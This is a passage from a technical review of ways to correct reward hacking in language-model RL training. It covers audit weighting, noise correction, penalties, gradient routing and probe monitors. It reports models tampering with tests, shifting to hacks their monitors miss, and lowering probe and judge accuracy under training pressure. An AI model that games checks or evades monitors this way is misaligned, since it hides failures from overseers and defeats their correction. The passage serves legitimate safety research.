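Weighting is more useful when the audit budget is very small. When only a tenth of passes were audited, the fewest-passes-first rule left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs. With the same budget, group-level correction reduced hacking to 0.82% in one run. Keeping the fewest-passes-first rule but multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 reduced it to 0.04%, also in one run. Auditing a fifth of passes was enough without any scaling.

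The second comparison used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzles in which a model can tamper with the check. Li and colleagues trained all parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 40 steps, starting from a 25% hack rate. Every partial design could audit 28% of passes, and the target in all designs was the reflected penalty. IPW used centered advantages, as the theory requires. The last column shows the difference in accuracy from the fewest-passes-first rule on 1,000 test problems, in percentage points.

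| Audit design | Runs | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits in the first run | Difference in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 3 | below 1% | 1,403 | – |
| Groups in random order | 1 | 50.12% | 2,368 | −5.3 |
| IPW on individual passes | 3 | below 1% | 1,341 | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Group-level correction | 3 | 0.35% to 2.19% | 1,429 | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Group-level correction, more audits where fewer pass | 1 | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 |
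| Every pass | 3 | 0.12% in the first run | 5,089 | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |

IPW behaved as the algebra predicts. Adding normalization in one run left hacking at 19%, and using the failure reward as the target instead of the reflected penalty left it at 15%. With centered advantages and the reflected target, IPW suppressed hacking about as well as the fewest-passes-first rule, but the models were considerably worse at the puzzles. In the second run, the IPW model solved about 41% of test problems, compared with 52% for the model trained with the fewest-passes-first rule.

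### The cost of noise

Both unbiased methods scored between 6 and 12 points lower in test accuracy than a biased rule with about the same number of audits. Group-level correction has the same expected update as a full audit, yet a full audit stayed within about two points of the fewest-passes-first rule in all three runs. The gap must therefore come from the randomness of the estimate, including how the method distributes its audits, rather than from the expected update.

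An experiment that changed only the audit probabilities supports this conclusion. When groups with fewer passes were more likely to be audited, the correction remained unbiased and gained 6.8 points over the version with equal chances. This was a single run, and its low audit count is somewhat misleading because Li and colleagues chose the probabilities using 1,000 other groups in which they had already checked all 5,250 passes.

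The evidence against IPW on individual passes is less direct, because IPW used centered advantages while the full audits used normalized ones. But normalization doesn't explain the gap. Without it, the fewest-passes-first rule gained about two points, which widened its lead over IPW to 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two runs tested.

Unfinished long answers seem to explain little of the accuracy loss. IPW left between 3% and 14% of test answers unfinished at the length limit, compared with at most 1.6% for the fewest-passes-first rule. When the researchers let the models continue those answers to twice the length, only 9 of 1,779 became correct. Group-level correction produced many unfinished answers in one run and few in the other two, but its accuracy loss was similar in all three.

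Li and colleagues did not identify which part of the randomness causes the damage. One candidate is gradient clipping. It would shrink an update dominated by a few heavily weighted groups but leave ordinary updates unchanged, so the weights would no longer balance. The size of the effect may also depend on the task. In the run_tests environment, group-level correction and the fewest-passes-first rule had similar test accuracy, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the comparison provides little evidence about noise.

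Another way to avoid weighting is to train only on audited groups and delete the rest. With the fewest-passes-first rule, this reduced hacking to 0.04% in one Countdown-Code run. But responses became much longer, and 34% of test responses contained no answer, almost all because they hit the length limit. The unaudited groups, which had more passes, apparently provided a useful signal despite their uncorrected hacks.

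The biased rule relies on hacks being concentrated in groups with few passes, a weakness that these averages don't show. When caught hacks received only the failure reward in the run_tests environment, hacking spread, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight random groups. Giving every group a small chance of being audited would at least let the trainer notice such a shift.

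### Subtracting the hack gradient

Audits can also correct the gradient without changing any rewards. Moya and colleagues estimate h, the gradient of the probability of a hack, and subtract a multiple of it from the usual update. They estimate h by inverse-propensity weighting again, this time applied to gradients. For each hack that an audit finds, they divide ∇log π by the audit probability, and they then average over all responses, counting every other response as zero.

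Subtracting h can also make correct answers less likely, because hacks and correct answers share the model's parameters. Their *projected audit correction* removes the part of h that points along g, the gradient of the probability of passing:

h⊥ = h − [(g · h)/(g · g)] g.

To first order, subtracting h⊥ leaves the total probability of passing unchanged. Every pass is either a hack or a correct answer, so any probability removed from hacks moves to correct answers. With a correction of strength λ, the full update makes hacks less likely if λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h · g, the rate at which ordinary training makes hacks more likely. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover all the hacks the model produces.

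They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of test answers were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the pass rate was 99.4% but only 2.2% of answers were correct. The corrected runs ended as follows, averaged over five seeds:

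| Share of passes audited | Correct answers, projected | Correct answers, not projected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

With projection, auditing a quarter of passes worked nearly as well as auditing them all and took only about 72 checks per run. With full auditing, 85% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection, compared with 66% without it, but this lead had disappeared by the end. The correction was at least as large as the ordinary update at each step.

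The method did badly when Li and colleagues tried it on Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimizer, and the original guarantees no longer apply. Hacking rose to 65% of responses with the adapted projection and ended at 15% without it. They point out that the method keeps the corrupt reward, so every ordinary update still reinforces hacks.

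Projection also weakens the correction as hacking spreads. If every pass is a hack, g and h are the same vector, so h⊥ is zero and the correction disappears. By the end of the projected Countdown-Code run, hacks made up nearly four-fifths of passes, so the two gradients were probably similar, and projection may have removed much of the part of h that opposed hacking.

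## Estimating the true reward from error rates or a model

Audits are costly, so most suspect responses go unaudited. A trainer can instead estimate the missing rewards from the error rates of the grader or monitor, or with a model that predicts the true reward from the response.

### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt a correction from supervised learning with mislabeled data. They treat the recorded reward r as a noisy copy of the true reward T, where both are 0 or 1. A wrong answer passes with probability ρ⁺, and a correct answer fails with probability ρ⁻. The average recorded reward is therefore

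E[r | T] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)T.

Solving for T suggests the corrected reward

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻),

which equals T on average if the denominator is positive. If ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, a pass receives 1.14 and a failure −0.29. A wrong answer then averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, and a correct one averages 1.

Normalization cancels this correction, because r̂ is a linear function of r and dividing by σ removes the slope. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use centered advantages or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. To get that estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the variance that the errors add.

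With centered advantages, the correction multiplies every advantage in a group by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). If the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the same for all prompts, this has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier correction for noisy graders as effectively a change in learning rate.

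El Mansouri and colleagues report fairly large gains on school math problems, where they trained small models using reward models in place of an answer key. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the problems, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. With centered advantages, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model, and the other three combinations of model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

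Removing noise probably does not explain all of this. When the researchers artificially flipped rewards at low rates, the corrected runs of Llama-3.2-1B reached about 71%, while training on the true rewards reached only 65.7%. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but larger advantages alone could have helped. Chance may also matter, because in one normalized variant the correction should have left the advantages essentially unchanged, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, a larger difference than most of the reported gains. The main experiments also omitted clipping, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that restoring it raised the uncorrected baseline by about six points.

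For reward hacking, the correction has a more basic problem, because hacks and correct answers have the same recorded reward. In the group of eight, three of the six wrong answers pass, so ρ⁺ = 0.5 and ρ⁻ = 0. The corrected rewards are 1 for passes and −1 for failures. Their mean equals the true mean, 0.25, so the correct answers get the right advantage, +0.75. However, the hacks also get +0.75, which doubles the hack mass.

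### Applying the correction to the flags

The formula is more useful when the trainer applies it to the monitor's errors. Among passing responses, the absence of a flag is a noisy sign of a correct answer. Let α be the fraction of hacks that the monitor misses and β the fraction of correct answers that it wrongly flags. The corrected rewards are then

- (1 − α)/(1 − α − β) for an unflagged pass;
- −α/(1 − α − β) for a flagged pass;
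- 0 for a failure, assuming that the grader accepts every correct answer.

If the monitor misses 10% of hacks and flags 5% of correct answers, an unflagged pass receives a reward of 1.06 and a flagged pass receives −0.12. The average reward is then 0 for hacks and 1 for correct answers.

The trainer can compute these values from the monitor's error rates alone, whereas the expected true reward of a flagged pass also depends on how common hacks are. With no false positives, the values reduce to the penalty that cancels the effect of missed hacks, derived in the section on penalties.

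In the group of eight, α is 1/3 and β is 0, so a flagged hack receives −0.5.

| Responses | No repair | Correction for grader errors | Correction for monitor errors | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | +0.375 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Two flagged hacks | +0.375 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| One missed hack | +0.375 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Three failures | −0.625 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
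| Hack mass | +0.141 | +0.281 | −0.094 | −0.094 |

Correcting for the monitor's errors gives the right hack mass and advantage for every honest response. Individual hacks still get the wrong advantages, and the errors in those advantages average out over many groups only if the monitor is equally likely to miss any hack. Dividing by σ would also bias the average, as it does with random audits.

### Errors that depend on the response

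Both corrections assume that, for a given true reward, the chance of an error does not depend on what the response says. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary by prompt in their theory but use one pair of rates for all prompts in their experiments. In the run_tests environment, ρ⁺ is 1 for responses that replace the tests with an empty function, so the denominator is 0. These responses get the same recorded reward whether their code is right or wrong, so no formula can recover the true reward from it. A calibration set made by inserting mistakes into correct answers would not reveal this problem, because it contains no exploits.

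Errors can also cluster by prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to math problems, scored by rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by a standard survey-sampling formula, eight responses carry as much information about the checker's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but reached 0.69 for answers with square roots, which are harder to parse.

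Xin acknowledges that this result does not refute the assumption behind noise correction. If some problems are more error-prone than others, errors pooled over many problems will be correlated even when they are independent within each problem. It is a stronger objection to using one pair of error rates for every prompt. Suppose a grader is always right on 80% of prompts and always wrong on the other 20%, and the two sets are equally difficult. Both overall error rates are 20%, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.67, including advantages on prompts where the update points in the wrong direction.

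The most harmful errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with specific errors built into the grader. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. Accuracy stalled at a higher level, 64.3%, when the word was "Certainly", because a model can begin with that word and still do the arithmetic.

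The initial error rate did not predict how much damage an error would do. In another experiment, the grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. Restricting this tolerance to one side reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start but made the final results worse. With the two-sided tolerance, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every response then had the same recorded reward, and rescaling the rewards cannot recover the difference between right and wrong answers.

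Errors that depend on the response can also be fairly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, which accept the same wrong programs every time. The other used about 105 extra tests per exercise. After 400 steps, success on new exercises differed by only 0.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7), although the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training.

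These leaks were real, since about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were definitely wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training. On the exercise that produced the most of them, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed from one another, so the model apparently had no single trick to learn. The runs were short and the models small, so a trick might still emerge in longer training.

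Zhang also found a way to estimate error rates for each prompt that takes little compute, a problem El Mansouri and colleagues leave to future work. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This leak rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded responses during training. A trainer can use prompt-level rates to decide which exercises to repair or drop, but not to separate responses within a group. In 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so any correction based only on the recorded reward would still reinforce wrong programs in those groups.

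In a related setting, *Checking the Checkers* reports that noise correction did not help when researchers replaced the answer key with the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rates. The survey also found no test of these corrections against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

### Predicting the missing reward

Error rates apply to whole classes of responses, so a trainer might prefer to estimate each true reward separately. In *regression imputation*, the trainer fits a model m(x, y) to responses with trusted rewards, then replaces each flagged reward with the model's prediction.

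A model fitted to the trusted responses can estimate the missing rewards if they are missing at random given the text and some trusted responses resemble the flagged ones. Under the rule that flags every response defining run_tests, no trusted response contains such a definition. One model might give these definitions no weight, while another might predict a reward of 0 for any response that contains one. Both would fit the trusted responses equally well but make opposite predictions for a flagged response with plausible code, so the estimate would depend on the model's design and earlier training.

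A monitor that misses some hacks makes the predictions worse. The only hacks in the trusted data are the missed ones, and all of them are wrongly labeled with a reward of 1. If the model's inputs include whether a response passed, it learns that every pass has a reward of 1. It then predicts 1 for every flagged hack, which is the same as making no repair.

Wei and colleagues showed a similar failure in simulated decision problems where higher rewards were more likely to be recorded. A regression fitted to the recorded rewards overestimates the missing ones, and they found that filling in its predictions amplified the selection bias. Their own method, which uses the next state to correct for the selection, became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. Their simulations involved several decisions in a row, so errors could accumulate. When a whole response counts as a single action, a wrong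 prediction enters only once per response, but it can still train the model to favor responses whose rewards the regression overestimates.

Retraining the reward model on its own predictions would add another risk. Chasalow and colleagues studied a system that had to navigate an 8 × 8 grid when information about its position was sometimes missing. It estimated the missing positions from a model of how it moved. In one test, this information was missing half of the time in a foggy corner and never elsewhere. Because the system had rarely observed that corner, its estimates could wrongly place it elsewhere. Updating the movement model on these estimates reinforced the error, and the system performed better when the model learned only from complete observations. Retraining a reward model on its own estimates for flagged responses could similarly increase its confidence without any new evidence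 about hacks.

A language model used as a judge has knowledge from outside the training run, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from the trusted responses alone. It can still be unreliable on exploits. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a judge predicted whether newly written tests would block known exploits. When the researchers ran the tests, the judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it had said a test would block its exploit. Accuracy can also fall as the model under training improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

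### Combining predictions with random audits

A trainer can use an imperfect model safely by auditing some of its predictions. Let m_i be the predicted true reward of response i, p_i the probability that the trainer audits it, and D_i equal 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The *doubly robust* estimate of the true reward is

r̂_i = m_i + (D_i/p_i)(T_i − m_i).

An unaudited response gets the model's prediction, m_i. An audited response gets m_i plus the prediction error, T_i − m_i, divided by the audit probability, p_i. Because D_i/p_i averages 1, the estimate averages m_i + (T_i − m_i) = T_i, however bad the model is. The name refers to a second guarantee, for when the analyst has the audit probabilities wrong. If audits depend only on the prompt and text, and m_i is the correct expected reward given that information, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is still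 unbiased. A trainer who designs the audits knows p_i, so the first guarantee is enough.

Inverse-propensity weighting with the failure reward as its target, from the previous section, is the special case in which the model predicts 1 for every pass. A better model reduces the noise, because the variance of each estimate is

(T_i − m_i)²(1 − p_i)/p_i.

This example uses the earlier prompt, which has 380 correct answers, 200 hacks and 420 failures. The monitor flags 180 of the hacks and 19 of the correct answers. The trainer audits every pass with the same probability. The table compares predictions by the sum of (T_i − m_i)², which is proportional to the total variance.

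| Prediction for flagged passes | Prediction for unflagged passes | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 36 |
| 0 | 0 | 380 |

Predicting the average true reward of each category lowers the variance by 82%. Predicting 0 for every pass nearly doubles the variance but introduces no bias. The trainer can estimate the category averages from audits in earlier batches. Using audits from the current batch would make each prediction depend on the audits meant to correct it, which could bring back some bias.

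Less noise might also recover some of the test accuracy that unbiased audits lost in Countdown-Code, but that is an open question. Missed hacks would still cause large, rare corrections. If the model predicts 0.95 for an unflagged hack and the trainer audits it with probability 0.1, the hack receives a reward of −8.55 when caught, close to the −9 it would receive under inverse-propensity weighting.

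As with inverse-propensity weighting, the guarantee holds only for centered advantages and for responses that have some chance of being audited. If the trainer audits only flagged responses, an unflagged hack always keeps the reward the model predicts for it.

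## Missed hacks and flags that change during training

The calculations so far mostly measure a repair's effect on a single update. But a repair also changes the model that generates the next batch of responses, and therefore how much the monitor catches later.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 responses are hacks. Eighteen are of a kind that the monitor always catches, and two are of a kind that it always misses, so its catch rate is 90%. If a penalty eliminates the first kind but doesn't affect the second, the catch rate falls to zero even though the monitor hasn't changed. In the missing-data framework, there are no missing rewards left, only misclassified ones. A correction based on the original catch rate then has no effect, because there are no flagged hacks to apply it to.

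### What a missed hack gains

In the group of eight, the advantage of the missed hack rises as the trainer treats the two flagged hacks more harshly.

| Repair | Flagged hacks | Missed hack and correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.375 | +0.375 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fill with 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 | 1 |
| Reflected penalty | −1.125 | +0.875 | 2 |

The last column equals 1 − v, where v is the replacement value. It shows how strongly the update favors undetected hacks over detected ones.

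The two correct answers gain as much as the missed hack does, so whether a harsher repair helps depends on which of them is more common and easier to learn. In the softmax model, let p_U be the probability of an undetected hack, p_C that of a correct answer, and m the mean reward after the repair. The expected update changes log(p_U/p_C) by

(p_U − p_C)(1 − m)

times the step size. The factor 1 − m is the advantage in the table's third column. A harsher repair therefore speeds up the change, by a factor of up to 2.3 here, but doesn't alter its direction. In this group, correct answers outnumber missed hacks by two to one, so they pull ahead, and they do so fastest under the reflected penalty. With one correct answer and two missed hacks, the hacks would pull ahead instead.

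Missed hacks are most likely to outnumber correct answers on exercises the model can't solve. If the two correct answers in the group had been failures instead, the missed hack would have an advantage of 0.83 under deletion and 1.125 under the reflected penalty, and the group would have no correct answers to reinforce.

### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues derived a more general condition that does not assume a separate parameter for each kind of response. They considered training without a monitor, with exact gradients and very small steps. Let q be the *hacked share*, the proportion of passing responses that are hacks. Let s_C, s_H and s_F be the averages of ∇log π over correct answers, hacks and failures. The hacked share grows exactly when

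(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_F) + q‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when a change that favors correct answers over failures also favors hacks over correct answers. The second term, *hack bias*, arises because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the passes. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the three averages stay the same. Growth in the hacked share can therefore lead to further growth, which only negative leakage can prevent.

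In the softmax model, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows when hacks make up more than half of the passes, which agrees with the earlier formula. The threshold can be lower when responses share parameters. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple decision problem with three starting values of q. When hacks began as 10% of passes, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, the hacked share grew, and correctness improved at first, then declined. At 50%, correctness declined throughout. The condition applies only to the current model, because the averages change during training.

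The same derivation shows how a penalty on flagged hacks can affect the missed ones. Let f be the probability of a flagged hack and s_D the average of ∇log π over flagged hacks. Giving them a reward of v adds

f v (s_H − s_C) · s_D

to the rate at which log(p_U/p_C) changes, where s_H now refers to the missed hacks. If missed hacks resemble flagged hacks more than correct answers do, the dot product is positive and a negative v works against the missed hacks too. This probably explains why checking only half of the groups was enough in Li and colleagues' run with the reflected penalty, since the unchecked groups contained the same kind of hack. A monitor that always misses one kind of hack doesn't provide this benefit unless the two kinds are similar.

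### Displacement to undetected hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tests such a monitor directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzles, which can be hacked in several ways. Their monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. At the start, 4.7% of responses were hacks, and just under half of these were detectable. After training with a penalty, the detectable kind had disappeared, but about 26% of responses were hacks of an undetectable kind. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

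A developer who looked only at the flags would have concluded that this model never hacked. When the researchers used only the recorded reward and the flags to pick the best of the ordinary training runs, they got a model that hacked 28% of the time. A few random audits would have exposed the problem, since ten random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one hack if 26% of responses are hacks.

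The softmax model doesn't predict this outcome. Undetectable hacks began at less than 3% of responses, while the model being trained could solve about 60% of puzzles in a version without the loophole, so correct answers should have pulled ahead. One likely reason they didn't is that a hack is easier to learn, because the same hack works on every puzzle and each success makes it more likely on the others, whereas each correct answer requires its own arithmetic. The 60% is also an average that includes puzzles the model rarely solves, where few correct answers compete with a hack.

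Deletion can also shift hacking toward hacks the monitor misses. The researchers trained a much smaller, 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments where the monitor again missed certain hacks. With either penalties or deletion, almost all the remaining hacks were undetectable. This may be because deletion also gives missed hacks a higher advantage than flagged ones, as the table above shows.

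These experiments show that displacement can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail in this way.

### Sending flagged updates to removable parameters

Their alternative, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), leaves the rewards unchanged and uses the flags to decide which parameters learn from a response. It adds two small sets of parameters to a frozen model, a *retain* adapter and a *forget* adapter. Each training step works as follows:

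1. The model generates responses with both adapters switched on.
2. Unflagged responses update both adapters.
3. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. A smaller batch from a separate *anchor* environment, where hacking is impossible, trains the model with only the retain adapter switched on.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

For the retain adapter, this is nearly the same as deletion, but the model that generates the responses still receives the full reward for detectable hacks. In the group of eight, the flagged hacks and the missed hack would all have an advantage of +0.5 before normalization. The update therefore doesn't favor undetected hacks over detected ones.

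In Countdown-Code, detectable hacks rose to as much as 38% of responses during training, but undetectable ones never became common. With the forget adapter deleted, the model hacked 1.6% of the time, down from 4.7% before training, and solved 79.2% of puzzles without the loophole, up from 60.2%. When the researchers updated both adapters on every response and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the low hacking rate depended on the routing.

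The researchers suggest two further reasons why GRAFT might work, though they consider their evidence for both limited. If the forget adapter has already made hacks of all kinds likely, an undetected hack causes only a small update to the retain adapter. The forget adapter may also absorb most of that update, because it already contains features related to hacking.

In the six simple environments, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties, although it hacked less, even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the detectable hacks. If the full model comes to hack every time, it produces no correct answers for the retain adapter to learn from. GRAFT also relies on what the forget adapter learns carrying over to undetected hacks. In one environment, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. Anchor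 training made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but without it, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six simple environments.

A supervised version gave promising but less certain results. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only 20% of those were labeled. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told the model to cheat, the GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

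### Random errors and realistic errors

The effect of ordinary penalties also depends on whether the monitor's errors are random or systematic. If the monitor misses all kinds of hacks equally often, a model gains nothing by switching to another kind.

Wong and colleagues compared the two cases in the run_tests environment, running each condition for 400 steps with ten random seeds. They counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if training degenerated until the model gave hardly any correct answers. As before, they flipped some of the true labels to produce random errors, and used a probe and a judge as realistic monitors. On a validation set, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%.

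Most runs that used a realistic monitor to apply an ordinary penalty still ended in hacking. A monitor with random errors and only 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved programming performance at least as well. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness during training.

The monitors also became less accurate as the models learned to evade them. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30–34% on the same runs. A second judge is therefore not an independent check, at least when it has similar weaknesses. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test exercises, compared with 12.7% for the weakest.

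### Screening or penalties with a probe

Wong and colleagues recommend screening, or deletion, when the monitor is a probe. This seems to contradict their 2025 benchmark, in which penalties suppressed hacking better. The newer experiments compared three ways of using a monitor:

- screening;
- a *thresholded* penalty, which is the same for every flagged response;
- a *progressive* penalty, which increases with the monitor's score.

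The new results agree with the old ones. The larger the monitor's share of the total reward early in training, the fewer runs ended in hacking (correlation −0.65). But very strong penalties caused some runs to degenerate, including 40% of those where the maximum progressive penalty was twice the reward for passing.

The recommendation to screen is based on how penalties affected the probe's scores. The researchers measured *representation drift*, which is how much the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when the trained model processes the same text as the original model. An ordinary probe penalty caused an average drift of −0.24, meaning the probe rated the same text as less suspicious after training, while screening caused no drift. Some screened runs still ended in hacking because the probe had missed certain hacks from the start. Screening had no advantage when a judge was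 used instead of a probe.

The algebra may explain the difference. A subtracted penalty lowers the reward of every flagged response, including honest answers and failures, so anything that lowers the probe's score is rewarded. Under deletion, a flagged response has an advantage of zero, while one that avoids a flag gets a positive advantage if it passes and a negative one if it fails. The advantages of unflagged responses average to zero, so there is no general pressure toward lower scores, although hacks still benefit from avoiding flags because they always pass.

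Training length also matters. In the 200-step runs of 2025, screening with exact labels kept hacking rare. In the 400-step runs, four of ten seeds ended in hacking under the same screening, even though the trainer had deleted every hack. The likely cause is the related behavior that deletion leaves in place.

To remove more of this behavior, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a lower threshold, which also flags many attempted hacks. They tested the combination in two new environments, along with easier training problems. In one environment, the model answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, it writes short biographies and can raise its reward by inventing facts.

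On the medical questions, an ordinary probe penalty didn't reduce hacking. The combined changes reduced it by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. But at the lower threshold, the probe also flagged 48% of honest responses in the validation data. On the biographies, the combined changes reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in validation but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Penalizing responses flagged by a stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking on the biographies by 86 points.

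The two findings are therefore compatible. If the model's updates can't affect the monitor, as when an audit runs the real tests, a penalty is the better choice because deletion doesn't discourage hacks. A probe, however, reads the activations of the model that the penalty is changing, so screening helps keep the probe accurate, though it suppresses hacking less than a penalty does.

### Fixed monitors that stop working

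A probe can also become less accurate without any pressure to evade it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models for four tasks, such as recognizing harmful requests. Duan then fine-tuned the models and tested the unchanged probes. The AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which involves no training, caused such a drop in only 2% of cases.

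The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, and new probes trained on these models recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a targeted test, realigning the updated activations with the original ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan studied ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the same repair would work after reinforcement learning against the probe.

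A monitor can fail without any visible change in the model's behavior. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of responses at first. The model never hacked, so every flag was a false positive. By step 400, the false positives had almost disappeared, but the probe's catch rate on known hacks from other runs had also fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would probably have missed many of the hacks.

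Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested fixed monitors over longer training. To prepare the monitors, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, read synthetic examples of hacking and honest programming. They then trained the model for 720 steps in an environment with known loopholes and compared two ways of using the monitors. *Reward shaping* penalized suspicious tokens and removed the reward for passing from heavily flagged responses. With a *direct loss penalty*, the training algorithm also calculated which changes to the model's parameters would lower the monitor's score, and made them.

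To check the monitors, the researchers had the trained models read 278 known hacks and 275 other responses. After 720 steps with the direct penalty, no monitor flagged any of these responses, across four monitor designs and three seeds. Most of these runs had also returned to hacking, but two had not, so a low hacking rate did not mean the monitor still worked. After reward shaping, the monitors still flagged nearly all the known hacks, and hacking stayed near zero in all three seeds.

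Reward shaping worked in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, while most probe penalties failed in Wong and colleagues'. The quality of the monitor may explain the difference. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained theirs on examples of the same exploits the environment allowed, whereas the probe in the run_tests environment was trained on general data on deception and initially caught only 51% of hacks. The models and training algorithms also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

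After training with the direct penalty, the main monitor design's scores had fallen below the original alarm threshold, but they still distinguished hacking tokens from others with an AUC above 0.99. A lower threshold might therefore restore the alarms, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether updating the monitor would keep hacking low in further training. Their check also used responses written beforehand, so it can't show whether the monitors would recognize new hacks written by the trained models.
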